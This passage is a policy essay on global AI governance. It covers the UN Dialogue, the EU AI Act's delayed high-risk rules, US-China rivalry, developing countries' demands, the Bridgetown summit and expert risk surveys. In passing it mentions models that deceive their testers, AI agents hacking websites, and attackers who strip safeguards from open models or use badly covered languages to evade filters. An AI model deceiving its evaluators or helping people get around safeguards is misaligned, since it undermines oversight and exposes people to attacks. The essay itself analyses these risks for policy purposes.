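People on both sides of the dispute over priorities asked for further measures. Civil-society groups wanted bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that worsens chemical, biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. They evidently saw no need to choose between present harms and frontier risk. Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican minister, who led the discussions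 on safety, want independent tests before release and a common safety baseline (Finlay 2026, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*). The baseline would combine human-rights law with existing texts, including the promises companies made in Seoul and UNESCO's recommendation on ethics.

The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, led by the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Swiss summit follows a month later. A small foreign ministry with one official for digital policy may have to choose which of the two to prepare for, in which case the negotiations would actually be competing.

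### Do voluntary promises postpone binding rules?

Some critics suspect that companies talk about future risks to protect themselves from regulation. In their account, a company warns of a distant catastrophe and offers to manage the danger with promises it has written for itself. Ministers can then announce progress without passing a law, and the company faces no new penalties for the harm its products do today.

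The AI Act is a good test because the EU had a binding law ready when the summit took place. If the critics are right, we would expect governments to have used promises about frontier AI as a reason to weaken or delay the Act, and companies to have welcomed rules on frontier AI while opposing other AI rules.

The EU's AI Act nearly lost some of its planned legal duties. In November 2023, less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy, which had all taken part, proposed that developers of the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT follow codes of conduct instead of detailed legal duties. However, they were trying to soften the rules for the most advanced models, not the rules on hiring software, and were widely thought to be protecting European developers such as Mistral. Their proposal failed, and the final Act contains binding duties for developers of large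 models.

The EU did later postpone rules on present harms. Its duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and welfare, were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moves the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts.

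Suppose a firm in Lyon sells software that sorts job applications. Under the old timetable, from August 2026 it would have had to check its training data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. It now has another sixteen months to comply. If the software rejects an applicant in spring 2027, she can still rely on discrimination and data-protection law, but she will find it harder to learn how the software reached its result.

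The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, explaining that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were guidelines and the national authorities that were to supervise companies. The Commission also wanted to reduce the cost of regulation and make European companies more competitive, and it did not give frontier safety as a reason.

Companies had asked for a delay on similar grounds. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause because they considered the EU's rules unclear and too complex. They wanted to pause the rules for general-purpose models, which include the frontier rules, as well as those for high-risk uses. This suggests they were probably not using frontier risk as an excuse to delay other rules.

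The Commission refused to pause the rules for general-purpose models. Developers of these models have had legal duties since August 2025, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents.

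In the month when protection against biased hiring software was due to begin, the EU started enforcing its rules on frontier models instead. This was mostly because the frontier rules were easier to prepare for, though a critic could fairly say it shows the EU's priorities. The few dozen developers of frontier models could follow a single code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The high-risk rules, which cover hiring software, affect thousands of firms in many industries and depend on standards that outside committees were still writing.

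Frontier work may have contributed to the delay only by drawing staff away from other work. The Commission's AI Office oversaw the code for general-purpose models while the Commission was also preparing guidelines for high-risk uses, and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for those guidelines. If the office moved lawyers from the guidelines to the code, part of the delay would count as crowding out. Records of who worked on what would show whether this happened. Keeping those lawyers on the guidelines would still not have finished the missing technical standards.

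The delay left some rules on present harms intact. Bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work have applied since February 2025. The amending law also adds bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, as the National Law Review reported.

Two companies' reactions to the code of practice fit the critics' suspicion better. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers frontier risk, and objected to the chapters on transparency and copyright, which are closest to present harms. Meta refused to sign any of the code, although it had made the voluntary promises in Seoul. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed all of it. Some companies clearly prefer promises to law, and at least one prefers rules on frontier risk to other rules, but neither preference decided the EU's timetable.

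### American opposition and rivalry with China

Cooperation on AI has also suffered for reasons unrelated to the summit's agenda, most clearly the change of government in Washington. In 2024 the United States led one UN resolution, supported another led by China and signed the Council of Europe convention. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. That order covered present harms and also required developers of very powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Revoking it therefore set back work on both present harms and frontier risk, which would be odd if one gained at the other's expense.

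His administration also opposed the UN's work. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the members of the Scientific Panel by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against, the Associated Press reported. An American diplomat called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, though two American scientists sit on it. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so it can make any UN agreement much less useful by staying outside it.

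Rivalry with China limits cooperation in another way. When China's resolution passed in 2024, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its positive role. According to ABC News, he also strongly criticised an American plan to restrict investment in Chinese AI and computer chips. The two governments could agree that poorer countries needed more access to AI while fighting over the technology that provides it. Brookings, a Washington think tank, saw the gap growing in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

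Concern about frontier risk has recently brought the United States and China closer. After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two countries, according to Axios. The talks exclude other countries and don't directly support development, but they probably haven't displaced much development work, because the two governments weren't going to negotiate a joint programme to provide computing power to Africa.

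Agreements on supply chains bear more directly on what poorer countries want. In November 2026 the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. They committed to protecting sensitive technologies, critical infrastructure, software and knowledge that AI depends on, according to an editorial in The National that welcomed the agreement. The agreement may give the signatories a more reliable supply of chips, but other countries could find chips harder to buy if members reserve them for one another or tighten export controls.

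Such a pact could reduce access to computing power even if no government worried about losing control of AI. Its purpose is to secure supplies and keep technology away from rivals, and frontier risk is at most an additional argument for it. The declaration is too recent for anyone to know whether it has left other countries with fewer chips. Governments were also addressing present harms that month. The National reports that the Emirates had signed a declaration in Paris a week earlier on protecting children from untested AI models.

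## What developing countries ask for and whether safety work helps them

A pact that reserves chips for its members would most hurt countries that already have few. But computing power is only one of these countries' development priorities, and many also want protection from faulty or dangerous imported systems. Work on frontier risk could help with some of these aims, hinder others or have no effect.

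### What governments have asked for

African governments set out their aims in the Continental AI Strategy, which the African Union's foreign ministers endorsed in July 2024. They planned to build computing infrastructure, data and skills, to attract investment, and to limit AI's risks. In Kigali in April 2025, many of them called for an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion in public, private and philanthropic money. That is twenty times the $3 billion António Guterres is seeking for his proposed UN fund, which would serve every region.

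India and Brazil can pay for more of this themselves. India, which put skills and access at the centre of the New Delhi declaration, rents processors to its researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices. Brazil's 2024 national plan includes a supercomputer and models trained in Portuguese. Both countries also want more influence over the rules. In July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, the leaders of the BRICS group of large emerging economies called for the United Nations, where every member has a vote, to take the central role in governing AI.

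Small island states have less money and fewer specialists. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants immediate investment in local infrastructure, diverse datasets and training for workers, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks*. She also objects to a few companies profiting from people's personal data.

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) reports that several governments at the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 questioned who decides what counts as safe. Liz Orembo works for Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. A Pakistani delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. A South African speaker demanded frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister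 pointed out that when a few countries own the infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about its risks.

Civil-society groups from these countries do not always want the same things as their governments. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance used their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* to ask for development based on human rights and within environmental limits. Many governments at the Dialogue gave more weight to access.

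A frontier safety measure can help one developing country and hurt another. For example, a rule that delays the release of powerful models might hold back Indian software firms that build products on them. Barbados has few such firms, so it would lose little and might gain time to prepare its banks for attacks.

### How large the gaps are

The UN Scientific Panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for everyone else. If the other 191 UN members shared that 10% equally, each would have about 0.05%. These figures are a better guide to who can build a frontier model than to who can use AI, because a health ministry that adapts an existing model to answer patients' questions needs far less computing power. But the ministry still needs some processors, reliable electricity and people who can run the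 system.

The difference in defences against cyberattacks is just as large. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, cited these figures from the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, Global Issues reported. A bank or hospital calls these specialists when someone has broken into its network. They find out how the attacker got in, help restore services and warn others. The more than 80 high-income countries have about six teams each on average, as many as all the low-income countries have together. Richer countries have more computers to defend, but that can hardly explain the whole difference.

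People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train their models on only a small fraction of them. The day before the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, the UN Scientific Panel published a brief on building AI capacity. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. According to Berliner Zeitung, panel member Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria said that more than 1,000 languages already have what they need to catch up.

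Rich countries share one of these gaps. The Panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to a Reuters summary in The Standard. Poorer countries therefore can't always get help with testing from a richer neighbour.

### Harms that frontier tests miss

Orembo makes the most developed case that the current focus fails African countries. She distinguishes *model risks*, which come from what a system can do, from *deployment risks*, which arise when an institution uses the system on particular people. AI safety institutes mostly study model risks, such as whether a model can help with a biological attack or deceive its testers. Orembo considers these concerns legitimate. But she thinks that more ordinary systems already threaten livelihoods, and gives examples:

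- a credit-scoring program that shuts informal workers out of borrowing;
- a digital identity scheme that citizens can't meaningfully refuse;
- an automated welfare system with no way to appeal;
- a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested.

A model can pass every test for frontier risks and still cause harm in a new country, because the people and institutions there are different.

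Her second argument is that common safety measures, such as transparency reports and voluntary commitments, depend on working courts, data-protection authorities with real powers, and a press and civil society strong enough to expose failures. Suppose a developer reports that its model often gives wrong medical advice in some languages. Where these institutions work, a journalist reads the report, a regulator tells hospitals to stop using the model, and an injured patient sues. The report changes nothing in a country where no regulator has the power to act and a lawsuit takes ten years.

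This argument also applies to present harms. A law against biased hiring software and a right to appeal against a welfare decision both need inspectors and courts too. If these institutions are weak, a summit on present harms that produced such laws would also disappoint African citizens. Some frontier safeguards depend less on these institutions. For example, a developer's built-in filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen also works in a country without a data-protection authority, provided it recognises the local language.

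Orembo's examples show that safety institutes leave serious harms untested, but not that African countries lost anything because of frontier work. The credit-scoring program might have gone untested even without the institutes. A country would suffer a real loss if a ministry relied on a foreign institute's tests when buying a system and cancelled local checks it would otherwise have made. Institutes could reduce that danger by stating which languages and uses their tests did not cover.

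Orembo wants a regional safety institute under the African Union, since few of Africa's 54 countries could afford their own. The institute would pool experts, test imported systems in African languages and collect evidence from civil-society groups, which often notice harms before officials do. Kenya belongs to the international network of institutes and has set up a scheme for supervising new AI applications, but Orembo says it still needs the technical capacity to test frontier models itself.

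### When controls limit access

Measures against frontier risk could also keep useful technology out of poorer countries. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. It exempted 18 close partners, but not India or any country in Africa or Latin America. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

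The American government wanted to keep powerful AI away from people who might use it to build weapons or mount cyberattacks, but it also wanted to stay ahead of China, so frontier risk was only part of the reason for the caps on chips. The caps would not have applied to small orders, so a university buying a few hundred chips would probably have been little affected. They would mainly have hurt countries that hoped to host large data centres, such as India and Brazil.

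Restrictions on open-weight models could affect many more users. A university in Ghana can download such a model, train it further on Twi, a local language, and run it on its own machines without paying for each question. Criminals can download the same model and remove its safeguards. If governments stopped developers from releasing their most capable models this way, misuse would be harder, but the university would have to rent access from a company or work with an older model.

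Demands for an off switch create a similar problem. A strict rule that developers must always be able to switch off their models would favour closed models and the companies that own them, because a company can shut down a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Governments could limit the damage by applying the rule only to models above a high threshold of dangerous capability. Most local uses, such as translation or advice for farmers, don't need a model that can break into protected networks.

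### Why safety work may help poorer countries most

AI makes it easier to attack a country from abroad, and developers can stop some of these attacks before they reach countries with weak defences. Speaking about the dangers from models built elsewhere, Gill said "the risk can travel anywhere and the capacity is not there". Guterres told the Global Dialogue that "safety travels with the technology" when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility.

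Stronger AI safeguards could benefit a poorer country more than a richer one. Suppose criminals use the same AI agent to attack 100 companies in each of two countries. Response teams and well-trained staff stop 90 of the attacks in the richer country but only ten in the poorer one. The agent's developer then improves its safeguards, and the number of attempts falls by half in both countries. If the defenders are as effective as before, successful attacks fall from ten to five in the richer country and from 90 to 45 in the poorer one, at no cost to the poorer country's treasury.

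In practice, criminals may prefer richer targets, which would narrow the difference. They may also switch to an open model with weaker safeguards, or phrase their requests in a language the safeguards handle badly. Testing in more languages helps with that last problem, and the same tests could reveal poor medical advice. How much frontier safety work helps development therefore depends heavily on how testers carry it out.

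| What developing countries ask for | How frontier safety work could help | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Shared machines for testing could run other work when they are free | Most businesses and universities would still need their own supply |
| Skills | People trained to test frontier models could also check welfare or loan software | Teachers, nurses and officials would still need training in using AI |
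| Local-language models | Tests would show where a model fails or becomes unsafe | Somebody would still have to collect text and speech and train the model |
| Protection from imported systems | Safeguards and incident warnings would reduce cyberattacks and misuse | Biased or unaccountable local uses would continue |
| A vote on the rules | Countries that produce their own test results could argue from evidence | The countries with the developers could still ignore them |

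Of developing countries' demands, safety work can help most with protection, which is closest to its own purpose. It helps much less with computing power and language data, which need separate funding. Gill also expects an indirect benefit. He told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that greater safety and trust would allow AI and its benefits to spread. This is plausible for hospitals and banks, which have a lot to lose from a faulty system, but many people adopt chatbots without waiting for proof that they are safe.

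### The danger of depending on a few companies

Some critics doubt that spreading AI quickly is good for developing countries. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the United Nations condemns the power of a few AI companies while promoting a kind of growth that adds to it. The Scientific Panel warned that a country relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may end up "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". Yet it favours spreading AI rapidly through health care, education and farming, which would require large private investments.

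Building AI at home may not give a country more control over it. As McNeil points out, a domestic company can open a data centre that still runs on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. If large technology companies contributed computing time, models and training to the proposed UN fund, the fund could make recipients more dependent on those companies' products.

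For example, a company might give an education ministry two years of free credits. The ministry builds a tutoring service around the company's model and trains 5,000 teachers to use it. When the credits run out, the ministry has to pay whatever the company charges or rebuild the service. It would have more choice if it had stored its data in a common format and tested a second model from the start.

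McNeil's objection is a reason to avoid some forms of access, but a weak reason to offer less access overall. Going without translation software would keep a clinic independent of Microsoft but wouldn't help its patients. Donors could give cash rather than credits, let recipients choose their suppliers and support open models. Each of these would reduce dependence on a single company, though nearly all large projects would still need foreign chips.

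His objection also concerns a conflict within development policy that would exist even if nobody worked on frontier risk. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Bridgetown summit that AI had to spread faster in the global South, although he also thought it was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety". Faster spread would benefit many people there and also bring customers to Microsoft.

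### Trading safety for access

Governments that disagree about priorities may still be able to make a deal through *issue linkage*, which joins two subjects in one agreement so that each side gains on the one it cares about more. Suppose one country is home to the main AI developers and another buys their products. Under a safety agreement, both would run an incident-reporting office, check systems before use and accept some delays to new models. Under an access agreement, the first country would pay for computing power and training in the second. The invented numbers below show how much each country gains or loses compared with no agreement.

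| Proposed deal | Country with the developers | Country that buys AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | +4 | −1 | The buyer refuses |
| Access only | −2 | +3 | The developers' country refuses |
| Safety and access together | +2 | +2 | Both accept |

The countries could not agree on either subject alone, but they can agree on both together because each gains more on one than it loses on the other. If the developers' country lost 5 instead of 2 by supplying access, the joint deal would leave it with a net loss of 1, and it would refuse.

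The buyer also has to trust the promise of access. It might set up its reporting office this year and wait until next year for the money. If p is the probability that the money arrives, the buyer can expect −1 + 3p from the joint deal, which is positive only if p is above one third. A country that has seen several rich governments break promises of aid might put p below that and refuse.

A more serious difficulty for poorer countries is that the developers' country could regulate its own companies without consulting anyone. If that gave it 3 of its 4 units of safety, it would prefer this to the 2 units from the joint deal. Developing countries therefore need to offer something that richer ones can't easily get alone, such as reports of attacks that begin on their territory, test results in their languages, or customers. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Emmanuel Macron argued that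 companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call to gain access to markets. A small country could achieve little by imposing this condition alone, but a whole region might achieve more.

#### The nuclear bargain and its limits

The best-known deal of this kind is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the parties recognised a right to civilian nuclear technology and promised to share it as fully as possible. The nuclear powers also agreed to negotiate on disarmament. The Elders, a group of former leaders, want a new global system for AI that draws on this treaty and on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections.

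The record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is somewhat encouraging, because almost every country has joined and few have built nuclear weapons since. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The offer of civilian technology was also only one reason countries did not build weapons, since many governments relied on an ally's protection or did not want nuclear weapons anyway.

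The bargain soon caused resentment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries then tightened their export controls, and many developing countries complained that this broke the promise of access. The nuclear powers still have their weapons. Governments that remember this may want an AI agreement to provide computing power and training from the start, rather than a promise of help later.

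The analogy fails most clearly on who must show restraint. Under the nuclear treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them. Most developing countries couldn't build a frontier AI model today, so a promise not to build one would achieve little. The main restraint would have to come from the United States, China and their companies, which already have the technology.

Inspections would also be harder. Inspectors can measure uranium, and the fuel in most power reactors needs much further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb. A person can copy an AI model onto a few drives, and the same model may write both a health leaflet and malicious code. Large data centres are easier to find and count, so an agreement could cover the training of the most powerful models, but it would do little about copies people had already downloaded.

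AI also differs from nuclear technology in its civilian uses. The nuclear treaty offered countries peaceful technology in return for restraint, but peaceful uses of AI, such as welfare software, cause many of the harms that worry Orembo. An AI agreement that gave countries access without local safeguards could therefore add to those harms.

Current proposals for sharing AI's benefits are less binding than the nuclear bargain. Guterres's fund would rely on voluntary contributions, and a UN-backed network for capacity-building now has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Neither plan makes help conditional on accepting safety rules. This protects poorer countries from pressure, but it gives rich governments less reason to pay, because they receive nothing definite in return.

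### The Bridgetown summit as a test

Barbados and the United Nations brought the two agendas together at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. Gill told Goldberg that AI models hacking into websites had prompted the meeting, but he did not want it to cover only frontier models from a few American and Chinese laboratories. He said risks could arise wherever people used AI without safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. The hosts excluded military uses from the summit.

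The discussion had two roundtables. One covered managing risk, including testing models, learning from incidents and preparing for emergencies, and the other covered access and inclusion. Mottley said that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that could not understand and regulate AI systems could not protect its people (谭, 2026, *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架*).

The crowding-out ratio, c, roughly measures how this affected the agenda. If the first roundtable counts as frontier work, F is 1. The second covered other priorities, so O₁ is also 1. If the hosts would have held no meeting without the summer's break-ins, O₀ is 0 and c is −1, meaning that concern about frontier risk led to a roundtable on development that would not otherwise have taken place. If Barbados would instead have hosted two roundtables on access, O₀ is 2 and c is 1. Gill's account of why the hosts called the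 meeting supports the assumption that they would not have held one without the break-ins, though as one of its organisers he had reason to present the two subjects as supporting each other.

#### The risk-management framework

Guterres used the summit to promote a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country carry these out. Including that support is a form of issue linkage, because it makes help for poorer countries part of the safety plan.

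Three days before the meeting, Gill described the framework as something countries could use to build their own safety systems. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. If the Barbadian health ministry wanted to buy a chatbot for patients, it could compare test results from other countries, since everyone would use the same terms and similar methods. It could then run its own test with questions in the local creole. If the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose and a nurse caught the mistake, the ministry would report the near miss so that other buyers could check for the same fault. Gill also mentioned insurance for the risks that remain.

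Reports differ slightly on Guterres's timetable for the framework. allAfrica quotes him as asking UN members to "begin discussions", while Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to develop it within a year. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, which draws on the news agency AFP, quotes him as asking for it in the coming year. The reports are compatible if he wanted discussions to start at once and finish within a year.

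#### Shared processors

Participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. Sharing could save a lot of money. If five ministries each need 100 GPUs for ten weeks a year, buying them separately would take 500 GPUs, which would sit idle for the other 42 weeks. A shared pool of 100 could serve all five ministries in turn.

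The saving from sharing machines disappears if everyone needs them at once, for example during an epidemic. The members would also have to agree on who goes first, which country hosts the machines and who pays to replace them. A pool would not remove the dependence McNeil describes, because somebody still has to buy the chips, but it would let its members run open models and negotiate with suppliers together. It could also serve both agendas, with a team testing a new model for dangerous abilities one week and a university training a speech system the next. That would require clear rules, or urgent safety tests might repeatedly delay the university's work.

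#### Mottley's off switch and liability

Mottley said that the power to cut off a purchased model "has to be a condition of the sale". A government could write this into its contract and make sure that its own staff could disconnect the model from public systems. Officials would also need a way to carry on without it, because a tax office that can't work without an AI model wouldn't dare disconnect it.

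An off switch for purchased services would not stop an agent that attacks from abroad. The liability that Mottley wants for frontier developers would help in that case, but a hacked bank would have to prove which agent had attacked it, and a company without offices or assets in Barbados might ignore a local court's judgment. The bank would then depend on courts in the company's own country. Orembo identified much the same problem with safety measures in countries with weak institutions, but here even excellent local courts might not be enough.

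Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large developer could refuse its conditions and lose very little. Caribbean countries would have more influence if they bought AI services together, and more still if larger buyers such as India or the European Union demanded the same terms.

#### A call without binding pledges

The summit ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. The hosts urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in building AI capacity in the global South. According to Xinhua, participants also wanted support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. According to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed*, Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said that the summit had heeded the Norway–Finland call. Her ministry also saw more attention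 to sharing AI's benefits evenly. Supporters of capacity building and supporters of frontier safety could therefore both find something they wanted in the result.

Neither group received a binding pledge. Berliner Zeitung found no firm funding in the call and no sign of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The GPU pools and the fund are only proposals. Guterres said at the closing press conference that the General Assembly had proposed the fund, but according to Verum Signal's *UN Secretary-General Guterres Press Conference* (2026), he had proposed it to the Assembly himself. A proposal from the Assembly would have shown that its members supported the idea, even if none had offered money.

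Concern about frontier risk has so far helped put development on the agenda of a safety summit, but it has not brought any funding for it. The safety half of the programme also went unfunded, so the lack of money is not evidence of crowding out. A clearer sign would be a government paying for its own model tests with money it had planned to give to the UN fund, but no government is known to have planned such a contribution.

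Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to keep pressing for the proposal. Gill named three meetings in 2027 where governments could take it further: the Global Dialogue in New York in May, the Geneva summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December. The Global Dialogue is not a negotiating forum. The G20 summit falls after the one-year deadline, and most developing countries are not G20 members, although the African Union is. Unless governments negotiate the framework in the General Assembly, the Geneva summit may be their best chance to settle what it contains and who pays for it.

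## How expert opinion on priorities divides

Governments preparing for the Geneva summit will get conflicting advice about what to put first. Every priority has the support of well-known researchers, so quoting them cannot show how common each view is. Surveys give a better idea, provided that readers check who was asked and how the question was worded.

### What experts worry about

The office of the UN's technology envoy ran the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, a poll of 348 experts from 68 countries, for the UN AI Advisory Body between 13 and 25 May 2024. The office invited people from its own and the Advisory Body's networks, then kept adding experts whom the first respondents recommended. A response rate would therefore be a poor guide to how typical the answers are.

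For each of 14 areas, participants rated from 1 to 5 how concerned they were that harms from AI would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread in the next 18 months". The table includes seven of these areas. Its second column gives the share of participants who were concerned or very concerned, and the columns after it give average ratings by nationality. The Western group consists of Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye. The table leaves out Eastern Europe because it had only 13 respondents.

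| Area of harm | Concerned or very concerned | Western group | Africa | Latin America and Caribbean | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to reliable information | 78% | 4.28 | 4.23 | 4.03 | 4.13 |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% | 4.03 | 4.45 | 4.43 | 3.93 |
| Inequality from control of AI | 74% | 4.06 | 4.29 | 4.20 | 4.02 |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% | 4.00 | 4.12 | 4.20 | 3.95 |
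| Discrimination | 67% | 3.79 | 4.24 | 4.17 | 3.74 |
| Wrong information in critical fields such as medicine | 58% | 3.53 | 4.03 | 3.71 | 3.87 |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of control | 42% | 2.95 | 3.32 | 3.33 | 3.31 |

Of the two kinds of frontier risk, these experts rated malicious use near the top of their concerns and loss of control near the bottom. The malicious use category also includes ordinary crime. The short time frame probably lowered the rating for loss of control, since someone may fear it in 2035 but not by the end of 2025.

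Experts from Africa, Latin America and Asia-Pacific worried more about other harms than about loss of control, but they still rated loss of control nearly 0.4 points higher than Western experts did. This does not fit the idea that it is mainly a worry of rich countries. African and Latin American experts also rated discrimination about 0.4 points higher, and African experts were the most worried about AI harms overall.

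The Advisory Body also compared people who train or develop AI with everyone else. Of the developers, 71% expected technical change to speed up, as did 76% of the others, so the two groups had similar expectations of progress.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a larger survey, sent only to people who publish AI research. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run the survey four times since 2016. Details of the latest round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. In December 2024 the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading journals and conferences the year before. About 10% replied, and 1,580 answers remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026.

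Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% put the chance at 10% or more. These figures cover both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, though they are often quoted as the chance of extinction alone.

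The same researchers were more worried about misuse of AI than about loss of control. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, was a substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were that concerned about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, about authoritarian control of populations and about growing inequality. Only 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. The UN poll had the same pattern, and since it also appears when researchers are asked about thirty years, a short time frame cannot be the whole explanation.

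With a 10% response rate, the results could be biased if worried people are more likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey had an alarmist slant. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked who had taken part that year and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That makes a large bias less likely, but comparing groups by, say, country or career stage may not show whether people who were already worried responded more often. The bias could also run the other way. According to Portfolio, the latest sample probably has too few people from frontier companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey draws on.

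A University College London team got a very different result with an open-ended question. It surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models appeared, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out. Team member Ananya Karanam writes that it asked researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio.

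### Likelihood, severity and the case for cooperation

Half of one group of researchers put the chance of an irreversible catastrophe at 10% or more, while hardly anyone in another group named such a catastrophe as their main worry. The samples differ, but the same person could give both answers, since a researcher could see a one in ten chance of disaster by 2060 and still worry most about the fake videos that people believe today.

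A ranking of international priorities combines three judgements: how likely a harm is, how bad it would be, and whether governments would reduce it better together than separately. The extinction question covers only likelihood, because it fixes the severity in advance. In the UN poll, people rate their "concern", so each respondent decides how to combine likelihood and severity. UCL's question leaves even more open to interpretation, since people may worry most about something they see at work every day.

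None of these questions is about what governments should do together. AI Impacts came closest when it asked about remedies in general. As Portfolio reports, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but respondents split almost evenly over which pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. So people who agree that AI could be very dangerous may still want opposite policies.

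*Expert Survey* (2025) shows a way to separate such judgements. Specialists rated 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security separately for importance and for tractability, meaning how much progress is possible soon. The researchers multiplied the two scores. The areas are technical, so a foreign ministry could not learn from the list what to negotiate. But governance experts could rate harms in a similar way and add a score for how much international cooperation would help. Biased hiring software might then score high for importance and fairly low for cooperation, because national inspectors can examine it themselves.

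### Frontier risk first

Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the case for cooperation on frontier risk to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), Britain had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and two members organised an informal one on hate speech and disinformation that December, a month after Bletchley. In September 2025, members raised digital inequality as well as military misuse, CADE reported in *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

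Bengio's main premise in 2026 was that no country can contain the risks of frontier AI by itself. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power as threats. He wanted governments to agree on what counts as an AI incident, set up a shared system for reporting incidents, and promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.

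Amodei proposed three kinds of cooperation:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- ways for states to evaluate frontier models and verify that others keep their commitments;
- common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, with notification of incidents that matter to global security.

Bans, inspections and shared tests depend on one another. A government has little reason to keep to a ban if it cannot check whether its rivals do, and inspectors cannot compare models unless they use the same tests.

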